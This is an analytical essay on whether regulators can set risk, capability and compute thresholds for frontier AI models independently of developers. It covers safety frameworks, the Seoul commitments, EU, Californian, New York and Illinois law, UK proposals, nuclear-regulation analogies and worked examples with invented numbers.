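# Can regulators set risk thresholds for frontier AI without relying on the developers they regulate?

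## What a risk threshold is and where developers come into it

A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company, a regulator or the public will accept from an activity. Older dangerous industries have had such limits for decades, and regulators usually set them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example from American aviation, where the chance of a failure that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. The companies that build the most capable AI models have set most of the thresholds for those models, run most of the tests and reported the results. People in AI policy are debating whether regulators could take over that work, and how much help they would still need from the companies.

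A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level that exists at the time. The developer is the company that trains the model. It uses a very large and varied body of text and other data, and the same model can then write software, answer medical questions or help to plan a chemistry experiment. In the first half of 2026, frontier models included Anthropic's Mythos, which, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across almost every major operating system and browser.

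Engineers know much less about how general-purpose AI models fail than about how aircraft do. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave three reasons why these models are hard to regulate. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning, sometimes after release, when users find better ways of prompting a model or connect it to new tools. Determined users get around the safeguards. Models also spread. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMa model (the numbers that make up the trained system) to researchers who applied for them, and within a week people had posted copies on several websites.

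### Compute, capability and risk

Three kinds of threshold turn up in the debate, and they measure different things.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), above which legal duties apply. The European Union's AI Act, for example, treats a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. Training computation is easy to work with, and a developer can forecast it before training ends, but it is a crude measure of danger. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, points out that better algorithms let companies build risky models with less computation, while some very large models may be harmless.

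A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a model's developer must add safeguards. Anthropic's May 2025 policy set one at the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Testers can at least try to find out whether a model has that ability.

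A risk threshold for AI would look more like the aviation rule. In the form Koessler and colleagues give, the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. This kind of threshold comes closest to what the public has reason to care about, but nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably. There is no long record of accidents to count, and the harm depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it, how skilled they are and how well society has prepared.

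Risk, capability and compute thresholds can work together. Koessler and colleagues propose first setting a risk threshold, then building a risk model, which maps the paths from an AI model's abilities to actual harm. They would use the risk model to set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the estimated risk passes the risk threshold. Day-to-day decisions then rest mainly on the capability threshold, while a compute threshold is used to pick out the models worth testing.

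In practice, companies have mostly started with capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues looked at the policies of 2023 and 2024 and found that developers asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm but paid much less attention to how likely that was. OpenAI's terminology obscured this somewhat, because at the time it called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds". The Frontier Model Forum defends capability thresholds as an effective compromise between the other two kinds, and it has a point about measurability. But unless a capability threshold comes with a stated level of risk, readers can't tell how much danger its author was prepared to accept.

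### How companies came to draw the lines

Early proposals gave government a larger role than it later took. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues, a group that included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, called for a process to set safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and ways to enforce the standards, possibly including licences. They described self-regulation as an important first step but unlikely to be enough.

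In 2023 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea of a safety framework, a document in which a developer publishes its own thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. A month later, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) recommended that companies set thresholds in advance, consult the authorities about them and inform the authorities when a model reached one. It also said that thresholds should be clear enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. The recommendations were not binding, and companies could judge for themselves which ones applied to them.

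In May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed voluntary commitments. Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company sets the thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, assesses whether its models have breached them, and in the extreme does not develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot bring back within them. Home governments have input "as appropriate". The next day, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on shared thresholds of their own. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, said that companies would establish the thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would together set the thresholds at which risks become severe.

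Four more companies signed later, making twenty. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve of them as having published a safety framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the signatories without one included France's Mistral and China's Zhipu AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded nine developers in July 2026 and found none outside the twelve with a framework. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had none, nor did DeepSeek or Alibaba, which had not signed at Seoul.

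METR's comparison shows how much the frameworks differ even where they address the same danger. Nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds. On biological weapons, OpenAI's threshold is whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help beyond what 2021 tools could. Meta's most serious threshold depends on whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Google DeepMind's refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. A model could plausibly cross one of these thresholds but not another, and each depends on a term that the company itself interprets.

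Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The scores cover only what companies have written down, and a company may do better or worse in practice. No company reached 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it will accept. A company that does not state its tolerance still sets one through its choice of safeguards, which determines how much risk remains, but outsiders cannot easily examine or contest it.

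Lawmakers have since built on these documents. Developers can show that they meet the AI Act's duties by signing the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes the thresholds they use. A violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as one. Both regimes require developers to have thresholds but leave them a large say in where to set them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis of American state bills up to June 2026, found that the modest bills that mirrored industry practice became law while the most demanding failed.

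Developers can also change their thresholds. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Some revision is healthy in a young field, but Stelling and colleagues observe that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders struggle to tell whether a developer is adapting its policy or backing away from its commitments.

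### Three public bodies

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. It is not a regulator and cannot forbid a release.

CAISI is the United States Commerce Department's testing centre for AI models. For most of 2026 it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By October it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name used in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

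The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. Developers that sign the Code of Practice send their safety frameworks to the AI Office.

### The steps, and two ways of relying on a developer

Setting a threshold and making it count takes several pieces of work, roughly in this order:

1. Decide how much risk is acceptable. This is a choice about values, in which someone weighs possible harm against benefits and the cost of safeguards. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate people to make it, a view with its own critics.
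2. Pick a measurable sign of that risk, such as training computation or a particular dangerous ability.
3. Test the model. Testers need access to it, and they need skill at elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do.
4. Check the developer's claims about its own test results, its safeguards and how it trained the model.
5. Monitor the model after release, since new tools and techniques can raise its abilities.
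6. Act when the model crosses the line. The response may be a ban, but it may also be stronger safeguards, further tests or a notice to a regulator with the power to veto.

Under the Seoul commitments, the company carries out or arranges nearly all of these steps. A regulator that wants to take over some of them will face two kinds of dependence on the company, which people often discuss as one.

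Relying on a developer's information means using data, logs or model access that only the developer can supply. Before a model exists, this covers facts about the training run. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) lists items such as the computing cluster's location, owner and computing power, the developer's security measures, and which outside bodies will test the model and for how many weeks. Relying on a developer's judgement means accepting its conclusion about where a threshold lies or whether a model has crossed it.

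A regulator can depend on a developer for access to a model without accepting the developer's conclusions about its risk, as an invented case shows. Suppose a regulator rules that no model may more than double a beginner's chance of completing a certain hazardous laboratory procedure. A developer hands over its new model with the safeguards switched off. The regulator recruits 400 beginners and gives half of them the model and half an ordinary search engine. Twenty of the 200 with the search engine succeed, and fifty of the 200 with the model. The uplift (how much more likely a person is to succeed with the model than without it) is 2.5 times, which is over the limit. The developer objects that the help is not "meaningful", because beginners would fail at a later stage. The regulator applies its own rule and blocks the release.

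Now suppose the developer had posted the model's weights online and the regulator had no rule of its own. The regulator could download the model and run the same trial without any information from the developer. But to interpret the result, it would still have to rely on the developer's judgement of what counts as "meaningful" help, as set out in the company's safety framework.

In practice, a developer exercises judgement when it selects information for a regulator. It chooses which version of the model to hand over, for how long and with which records. If the regulator does not know what it is missing, these choices may shape its conclusion.

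A regulator may also depend on test methods. Those for frontier models are immature, and developers are among the main people devising them. It needs staff who can draw out a model's full capabilities, and it competes with developers to hire them. It needs funding, which for CAISI is $10 million a year. Where no law compels access, it can test a model only with the developer's consent.

It also needs some distance from its own government. In November 2026, Associated Press reporting in América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* cited two anonymous former officials who said CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Some critics fear that officials will alter or bury its findings out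 of deference to the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

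## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

A government that wants its own risk threshold must first choose exactly what to limit. "Catastrophic harm from AI" is too loose, because two officials could agree on the phrase and count different things. Koessler and colleagues examined how regulators in aviation, nuclear power, shipping, space launch and the transport of hazardous materials write their limits, and identified the choices needed to give a numerical limit a clear meaning. A government can make most of these choices without information from a developer.

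### What goes into the number

A threshold has to specify which harm scenario or group of scenarios it covers, such as deaths from biological attacks or economic damage from cyberattacks on power grids. The wider the group, the higher the threshold can reasonably be, since each scenario makes up only part of the total. US rocket launch regulators once had three separate limits of 30 in a million, for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced them with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined, which is roughly the sum. A regulator that took a threshold meant for all AI-assisted attacks and applied it separately to biological, chemical and cyber attacks would accept three times the risk it intended.

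Regulators also have to specify how severe a harm each threshold covers. Many have one limit for the risk that an individual dies and another for accidents that kill many people at once. The American oil and gas industry has to meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons, so a threshold can also reflect views about who deserves extra protection.

A risk threshold also needs a time period. Aviation measures risk per flight hour and nuclear power per reactor-year. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months would fit the business cycle, but they note that developing a biological weapon may take several years, so a one-year limit could leave out a harm the threshold is meant to cover. The geographic boundary is harder to set. American nuclear regulators consider individuals within one mile of a plant and the population within fifty. People use frontier models all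 over the world, and a cyberattack can hit any connected system, so an AI threshold may have to count harm everywhere. This is awkward for a national regulator because its country's voters are only some of the people at risk.

A regulator must also specify which harms count as caused by the model. Lawyers ask whether the harm would have happened without the model. That test alone would include a huge number of cases where the model contributed very little, so the paper suggests a narrower rule covering harms that stem directly from building, releasing or using the system. Under such a rule, harm from a criminal's use of a model would count, but a worker losing their job to it would not.

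The last definition is the baseline, the level of risk with which the regulator compares the model. Cyberattacks and biological weapons existed before AI, so for these dangers Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the increase in risk that the model causes. They would state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The size of the increase depends on the baseline, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use different baselines in their biological thresholds. A developer could also compare its new model with those its competitors already sell. If five models come out in turn, each might add 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack compared with the one before. Under a limit of 2 in 10,000, no developer would have crossed the threshold, yet the chance would have risen by 5 in 10,000. Koessler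 and colleagues also warn against including systems that competitors are expected to release in the baseline, since each company could then justify reckless behaviour by expecting it of the others.

Regulators choose the acceptable level of risk only after all this, and they have mostly done so in one of three ways. Some have looked at the risks people already accept, such as those of driving. Most appear to have copied limits from another industry or country. A few, notably in shipping, have tried to weigh costs and benefits systematically.

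Copying has led many regulators to the same limit on risk to an individual, a one-in-a-million chance of death per year. It has not produced similar agreement about large accidents. A survey that Koessler and colleagues cite found limits on the yearly likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion. The first figure is a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, and the second is a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels. An AI regulator borrowing a limit could therefore defend almost any number in that range, which spans a factor of 100,000.

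Weighing costs against benefits requires figures that are hard to get, although it looks more principled. Shipping regulators used company revenue to estimate aviation's benefit for each death it risks, then applied the same ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefit, because much of that benefit may come from scientific advances that never appear in a developer's accounts.

The cost of safeguards matters too, and many industries account for it by setting two risk thresholds. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Under such a system, an operator whose risk falls between the thresholds must reduce it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. This rule is called ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". Critics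 say it is vague and stifles innovation. Applied to AI, it would also make the regulator rely on the developer, which knows best what another safeguard would cost.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a regulator decides that a new model may raise the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack by at most 1 in 10,000, compared with a world in which the model doesn't exist. Intelligence analysts tell it to expect five attempts a year, and it assumes that a fifth of them would involve the model. All these numbers are invented. The limit on each assisted attempt follows from them:

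allowed rise per assisted attempt = yearly tolerance ÷ (attempts per year × share using the model)

= 0.0001 ÷ (5 × 0.2) = 0.0001

Only one attempt a year would use the model, so the whole allowance applies to that attempt, and the model may raise the attempt's chance of success by no more than 0.01 percentage points. (This calculation adds the chances of separate attempts, which is accurate enough when all the chances are small.) This tolerance is lenient by the standards of some other industries. The British limits for transporting dangerous substances treat a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people as unacceptable.

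The invented trial from earlier, with 200 beginners using the model and 200 using a search engine, would be too small to show that the model stays within the limit, even assuming that beginners without the model never succeed. If the model gives each user a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, there is only a 2% chance that any of the 200 succeeds. If none does, the regulator can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 1.5%, which is 150 times the limit. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success at the 1 in 10,000 rate, the regulator would need about 30,000 people using the model.

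The trial must be even larger if beginners sometimes succeed unaided. If they do so once in a thousand attempts, for example, the trial has to distinguish a success rate of 0.10% from one of 0.11%. That takes about 1.6 million people in each group for the usual standard of evidence (an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the 5% significance level). No laboratory trial of help from AI has come close to these sizes.

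Testing the whole attack would also be unethical. Researchers instead test a harmless substitute for one stage, and someone then estimates how the other stages would go. Suppose that 10% of the search-engine group and 25% of the model group complete the tested stage, and that the model helps with no other stage. The model then raises the chance of a successful attack by 15 percentage points multiplied by the chance that all the other stages succeed, so the verdict on the model's risk depends heavily on the estimate for those stages.

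| Chance that all the other stages succeed (invented) | Rise at the tested stage that would reach the limit | People needed in each group to detect that rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 150 | 1.5 percentage points | about 6,700 |
| 1 in 1,500 | 15 percentage points | about 100 |
| 1 in 15,000 | no possible rise would reach it | not applicable |

A trial with 200 people in each group would very probably detect a 15-point rise. But the regulator couldn't tell from the trial whether the model exceeds the limit, because that also depends on how often the other stages succeed. With the same trial result, the model would be at ten times the limit if they succeed once in 150 attempts, and at a tenth of the limit if they succeed once in 15,000.

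The developer has only some of the missing numbers. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence about malicious actors and society's weak points. In the example, intelligence agencies and weapons experts would estimate the number of attempts and the difficulty of the other stages. The share of attackers who would use the model is partly a question about the developer's customers. That share matters a good deal, because if three attempts a year involved the model instead of one, the allowed rise per attempt would fall to a third.

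### Informing a decision without settling it

Uncertainty on this scale is the main reason Koessler and colleagues want a risk threshold to inform two decisions rather than work as a strict rule that automatically stops a release when an estimate exceeds it. The first decision is where to set the capability threshold, which would also draw on expert judgement and ordinary principles of safe design, such as having several independent layers of protection. The second is what to do about a particular model. An estimate above the risk threshold might oblige the developer to tell its board or a regulator, or to run further tests with outside evaluators.

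I think the paper's most persuasive argument for setting a numerical threshold, despite such poor estimates, is about timing. Once a company has spent heavily on a model, it has strong reasons to find the risk acceptable, and a threshold fixed beforehand makes that harder.

A numerical risk limit also lets a regulator compare dangers. Without one, a capability threshold for cyberattacks may allow far more expected harm than a threshold for biological weapons, even though nobody decided that it should. A limit on risk also leaves developers free to find cheaper or better safeguards, whereas a rule requiring particular safeguards might soon be out of date.

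But a threshold that can block a product gives its developer a reason to produce low risk estimates. When evidence is limited, a company can reach the result it wants and still look rigorous. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in more outside assessors and splitting the estimate between them. For a biological attack, separate people would judge how much the model helps with the idea, with acquiring the material, and with magnifying, formulating and releasing it. An assessor who sees only one stage would find it harder to steer the total. They also concede that a regulator may need to make its own risk estimates to check compliance, which takes a lot of effort and expertise.

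Under their proposal, a company may keep a capability threshold that a risk estimate suggests is too loose, if it has good reasons to think the estimate is unreliable or if the capability is very beneficial. That is sensible advice for an honest company with bad data. But if the company also decides what counts as a good reason, the risk threshold constrains it very little. A regulator could keep the flexibility and fix much of this weakness by requiring the developer to put its reasons in writing and reserving the right to reject them.

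Another objection is that general-purpose AI, like electricity, has so many uses that its producer can't foresee or prevent every harm. The paper responds that courts have long dealt with this problem by limiting which consequences a person is held responsible for, and that regulators can do the same. It argues that the case for imposing risk thresholds on developers is strongest where a single event could cause large-scale harm and no company further down the supply chain could be held accountable.

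### Who sets the tolerance now

At present, developers mostly decide how much risk is acceptable, and they mostly don't state the level they chose, as their low scores from Stelling and colleagues on this point show. The EU's Code of Practice doesn't set a level either. It asks signatories to define capability tiers, but a tier can be measurable without specifying how many expected deaths, or how much expected damage, the signatory was willing to accept.

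A company can also change a threshold that it set itself. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and that July the Future of Life Institute recorded that Anthropic and other developers had retreated from earlier pledges to pause. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but it did not need a regulator to agree with them.

Developers sometimes hold back a product. In October 2026, Tom Duff Gordon, an OpenAI policy executive, told British MPs that the company had scrapped the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns. According to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*, he said the model "didn't refuse enough" and offered the decision as evidence that OpenAI takes safety seriously. The decision is some evidence of that, since withholding a finished model costs money. But OpenAI itself decided how much refusal was enough, and another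 company with the same test results could have released the model.

### Who experts and MPs think should set it

Koessler and colleagues hold that regulators have the best claim to decide how much risk is acceptable, and there is a good case for this view. The harm falls largely on people who have no say in a company's decisions, and weighing it involves judgements about the value of a life, the interests of future generations and how cautious to be when little is known.

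Experts surveyed on this question were less willing to let any single body decide. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 people in the autumn of 2024: 268 from the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 AI researchers from outside it. The 166 who took part rated 98 statements on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. A separate public consultation collected wider views.

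Survey participants generally agreed that several groups should set thresholds together, rather than companies or governments alone. They wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and governments could enforce. They saw conflicts of interest as a problem because companies might underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. Most wanted companies to disclose publicly when a model crossed one. There was no consensus on how to justify a particular threshold, although the survey offered methods used in other industries, including cost-benefit analysis, expert opinion and borrowing thresholds from elsewhere.

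These results deserve moderate weight. Schuett and colleagues did not ask participants whether thresholds were a good idea, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied that they were. Some participants doubted it anyway. About 160 people answered the opening questions, but about 127 answered the one on who should set thresholds. Jonas Schuett co-wrote both this survey and the Koessler paper, so the two are not fully independent, though the survey results only partly support his earlier view on this point. Agreement that several groups should set a threshold together also leaves open who decides when they disagree, which is likely to happen often if one group sells the model and another would bear the harm.

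British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that the government must ultimately decide which risks society should accept, accountable to Parliament and informed by research institutions. The committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety, starting with the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds.

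The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* describes the committee's proposal to divide responsibility between three bodies. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, UK AISI would supply technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the resulting requirements, with powers that include stopping a release. The committee heard developers promise not to release unsafe models, but it also heard that they apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. It wants firms, the public and Parliament to know who sets the limits, on what evidence, and how to challenge them.

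This arrangement would leave the value judgement to people whom voters can remove, and keep it separate from the testing. It would not make ministers neutral. The committee calculates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and a minister hoping for that growth may be tempted to set a high tolerance for risk. Publishing the tolerance and the reasons for it would at least let opponents object if they think it is too high. Britain also has limited reach, since firms headquartered in the United States and China develop most of the leading models.

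The government has so far offered principles. At the end of November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement under which humans would always keep control of AI systems. The four guardrails in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* include openness about risks and independent checks on how developers manage them. None specifies a likelihood or severity of harm, so a tester could not use them to decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. UK AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and those may be more specific.

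### The case for leaving it to developers

The hypothetical trial supports the Frontier Model Forum's case for capability thresholds, at least on measurement. If an official blocked a release because of an estimate that might be wrong by a factor of 100, the official would have trouble defending the decision, and the developer would have reason to complain.

A regulator can set a limit on how much added risk of an attack the public should bear before it knows whether any model exceeds that limit. A developer faces the same uncertainty when it chooses a capability threshold, because it needs some idea of how dangerous a model with that level of ability would be. If the developer doesn't write that estimate down, no one else can see how uncertain it is. The difficulty of measuring risk gives regulators good reason to enforce their limit through capability thresholds, but much less reason to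 let companies decide how much risk those thresholds should allow.

The other argument for letting developers decide is that they have the expertise. Their staff know how the models behave, which safeguards work and what those safeguards cost. A regulator that ignored them could set a limit that no useful model would meet, or one that had no effect. But a developer can know what a safeguard costs without knowing how much danger other people should accept to avoid the expense. Developers also lack some of the necessary knowledge, because governments hold the intelligence about likely attackers. A regulator can rely on developers for costs, test results and usage data and still decide for itself how much risk is acceptable.

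### How nuclear regulators divide the work

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has worked in roughly this way for decades, setting numerical safety goals for the risk that nuclear plants pose to the public. Koessler and colleagues report that it consulted the public on these goals and compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor for generating electricity. The commission uses the goals to judge whether plants in general need new safety requirements, so the goals mostly affect plants indirectly, much as the paper recommends for AI.

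Operators calculate the risk of their own plants, and the commission can check their figures with its own Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models. The commission still needs operators to tell it how each plant is built and run, but it chose the goals and can work out for itself how a fault at a plant affects the risk.

The method depends on breaking a rare disaster down into more common failures. Suppose a reactor loses cooling only if its main pump fails, the backup pump fails and the staff don't respond in time. If the chances are 1 in 100, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, and the failures are independent, the chance of all three is 1 in 100,000. Engineers will probably never see that accident at the plant they are studying, but they can count how often pumps fail, because there are many pumps and they fail fairly often.

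AI has no record of failures comparable to that of nuclear reactors. Our understanding of how a model's abilities could lead to actual harm is still crude, so an estimate may miss the route that matters. Unlike pump failures, attacks are deliberate. People who want to misuse a model will try one approach after another and tell others what worked. This means the failures aren't independent, and multiplying their probabilities can greatly underestimate the total risk. A reactor also stays much the same for years, while a developer may replace a model within months, before anyone has gathered much of a record on it.

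The paper recommends collecting data on near misses, small-scale harm and the conditions that precede larger accidents, which would give AI regulators something closer to the pump records. Developers are likely to see many of these events first, in their own tests and in their customers' use of the models. British law does not require them to report these events, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the absence of mandatory incident reporting among the ten gaps it identifies.

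## Thresholds based on computing power and company size

A regulator that cannot yet estimate a model's risk can still set a legal threshold based on something simpler to measure. Lawmakers in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all chosen training compute, and the three states have added a company revenue threshold. A legislature can set both thresholds without testing a model or asking a developer for anything.

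*Regulating the AI Frontier* (2023), Toner and Fist's summary of a series of workshops on how to define a frontier model, gives other reasons to use compute. Among models of a given type, those trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Compute is also fairly easy to define, measure and verify. The largest training runs already cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars in 2023, so a high threshold would not affect small developers. The workshops had some ties to the industry, since staff of Microsoft and OpenAI contributed technical advice and Toner sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board.

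### Counting the operations

For many language models, one multiplication gives a good estimate of training compute. A model learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. This gives:

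training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. With 20 trillion tokens, it would take 1.2 × 10^25, just over. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens would reach the American states' threshold of 10^26 at about 830 billion parameters.

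The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the AI Act give this formula for some "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. Someone who knew only such a model's total number of parameters would overestimate its compute, perhaps several times over.

The guidelines also work through eight small, unnamed models, and the larger ones don't always take more compute to train. A model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while one with only 600 million took 1.3 × 10^23 because its developer trained it on about eleven times as many tokens. The two fall on opposite sides of a lower EU threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission uses as one sign that a model is general-purpose, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose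 AI models* (2025).

### What the laws say

The EU has the lower of the two frontier thresholds and the more elaborate procedure. The European Commission's *Article 51*, in the version current in July 2026, presumes that a model poses systemic risk when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can change this number by delegated act, which is secondary legislation that doesn't require lawmakers to reopen the whole AI Act.

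Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Developers should often know before training starts because they have to allocate the compute in advance, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a copy of the lawmakers' explanatory text.

The developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It has to substantiate the argument, and the Commission can reject it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria, listed on artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the data, and the compute, which officials may infer from the estimated cost, duration or energy use of training. A developer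 that disagrees can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

California's threshold is ten times higher. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later training through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Every developer of such a model has some duties, but only a "large" developer must publish a safety framework with thresholds. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

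An earlier New York State Senate text of the RAISE Act covered models above 10^26 operations only if the compute also cost more than $100 million, "as reasonably assessed by the person doing the training". A separate clause covered distilled models, which learn by imitating a larger model. Maldonado reports in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, California's revenue test replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer.

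Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). It uses the same 10^26 threshold (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*) and the same $500 million revenue test (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). It also requires yearly outside audits of large developers.

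Revenue is even easier to establish than compute, because companies already keep accounts. But it measures whether a company can afford to comply and has little to do with how dangerous its model is. Suppose a start-up raises $2 billion from investors, earns $50 million a year and trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. California would require it to publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but not to have a safety framework, and therefore not to set capability thresholds. The EU's presumption would cover the same start-up because it has no revenue test.

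Choosing a compute threshold is easy partly because nobody has to show that danger begins at that level. Maldonado finds no strong technical basis for any of these definitions. The 10^26 figure comes from the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI, issued when no model on the market had crossed it.

### Who does the counting

In practice, developers estimate their own computing power use. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that a notification to the Commission must include the estimated compute and the method used to calculate it. Under the guidelines, the developer may choose any method if, in its own "best judgement", the estimate is accurate to within 30%. The developer must also document its assumptions.

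A developer could in good faith report 9 × 10^24 FLOP for the 100-billion-parameter model above and be within that permitted margin of error, even if the true figure was as high as 1.17 × 10^25. The model would then be over the threshold, and the Commission would have received no notification.

The developer also has to decide which compute to count. The European Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of private training text and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. It doesn't have to count compute used for publicly available synthetic text, safety tests, or failed experiments whose results it discards. The developer's logs would show whether a data centre running at full power for three months was training a model or running a long series of failed experiments, but an outsider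 watching the data centre couldn't tell.

Even a company that builds on someone else's model may not know how much compute was used to train it. A company that modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the Commission provides substitute thresholds for companies that can't be expected to know or estimate the original training compute.

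The American laws require less disclosure. SB 53 does not require developers to publish a new model's compute. The disclosure statement in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, though the office that runs the scheme can require more. A developer that concludes it is below 10^26 does not have to file anything, so the state would have to discover a mistake in some other way.

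California's lawmakers anticipated this problem. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. Among other things, it must consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.

### What a regulator could work out for itself

An official with records of the hardware could make a separate estimate. The Commission's guidelines give a second formula for this:

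training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × share of peak speed achieved

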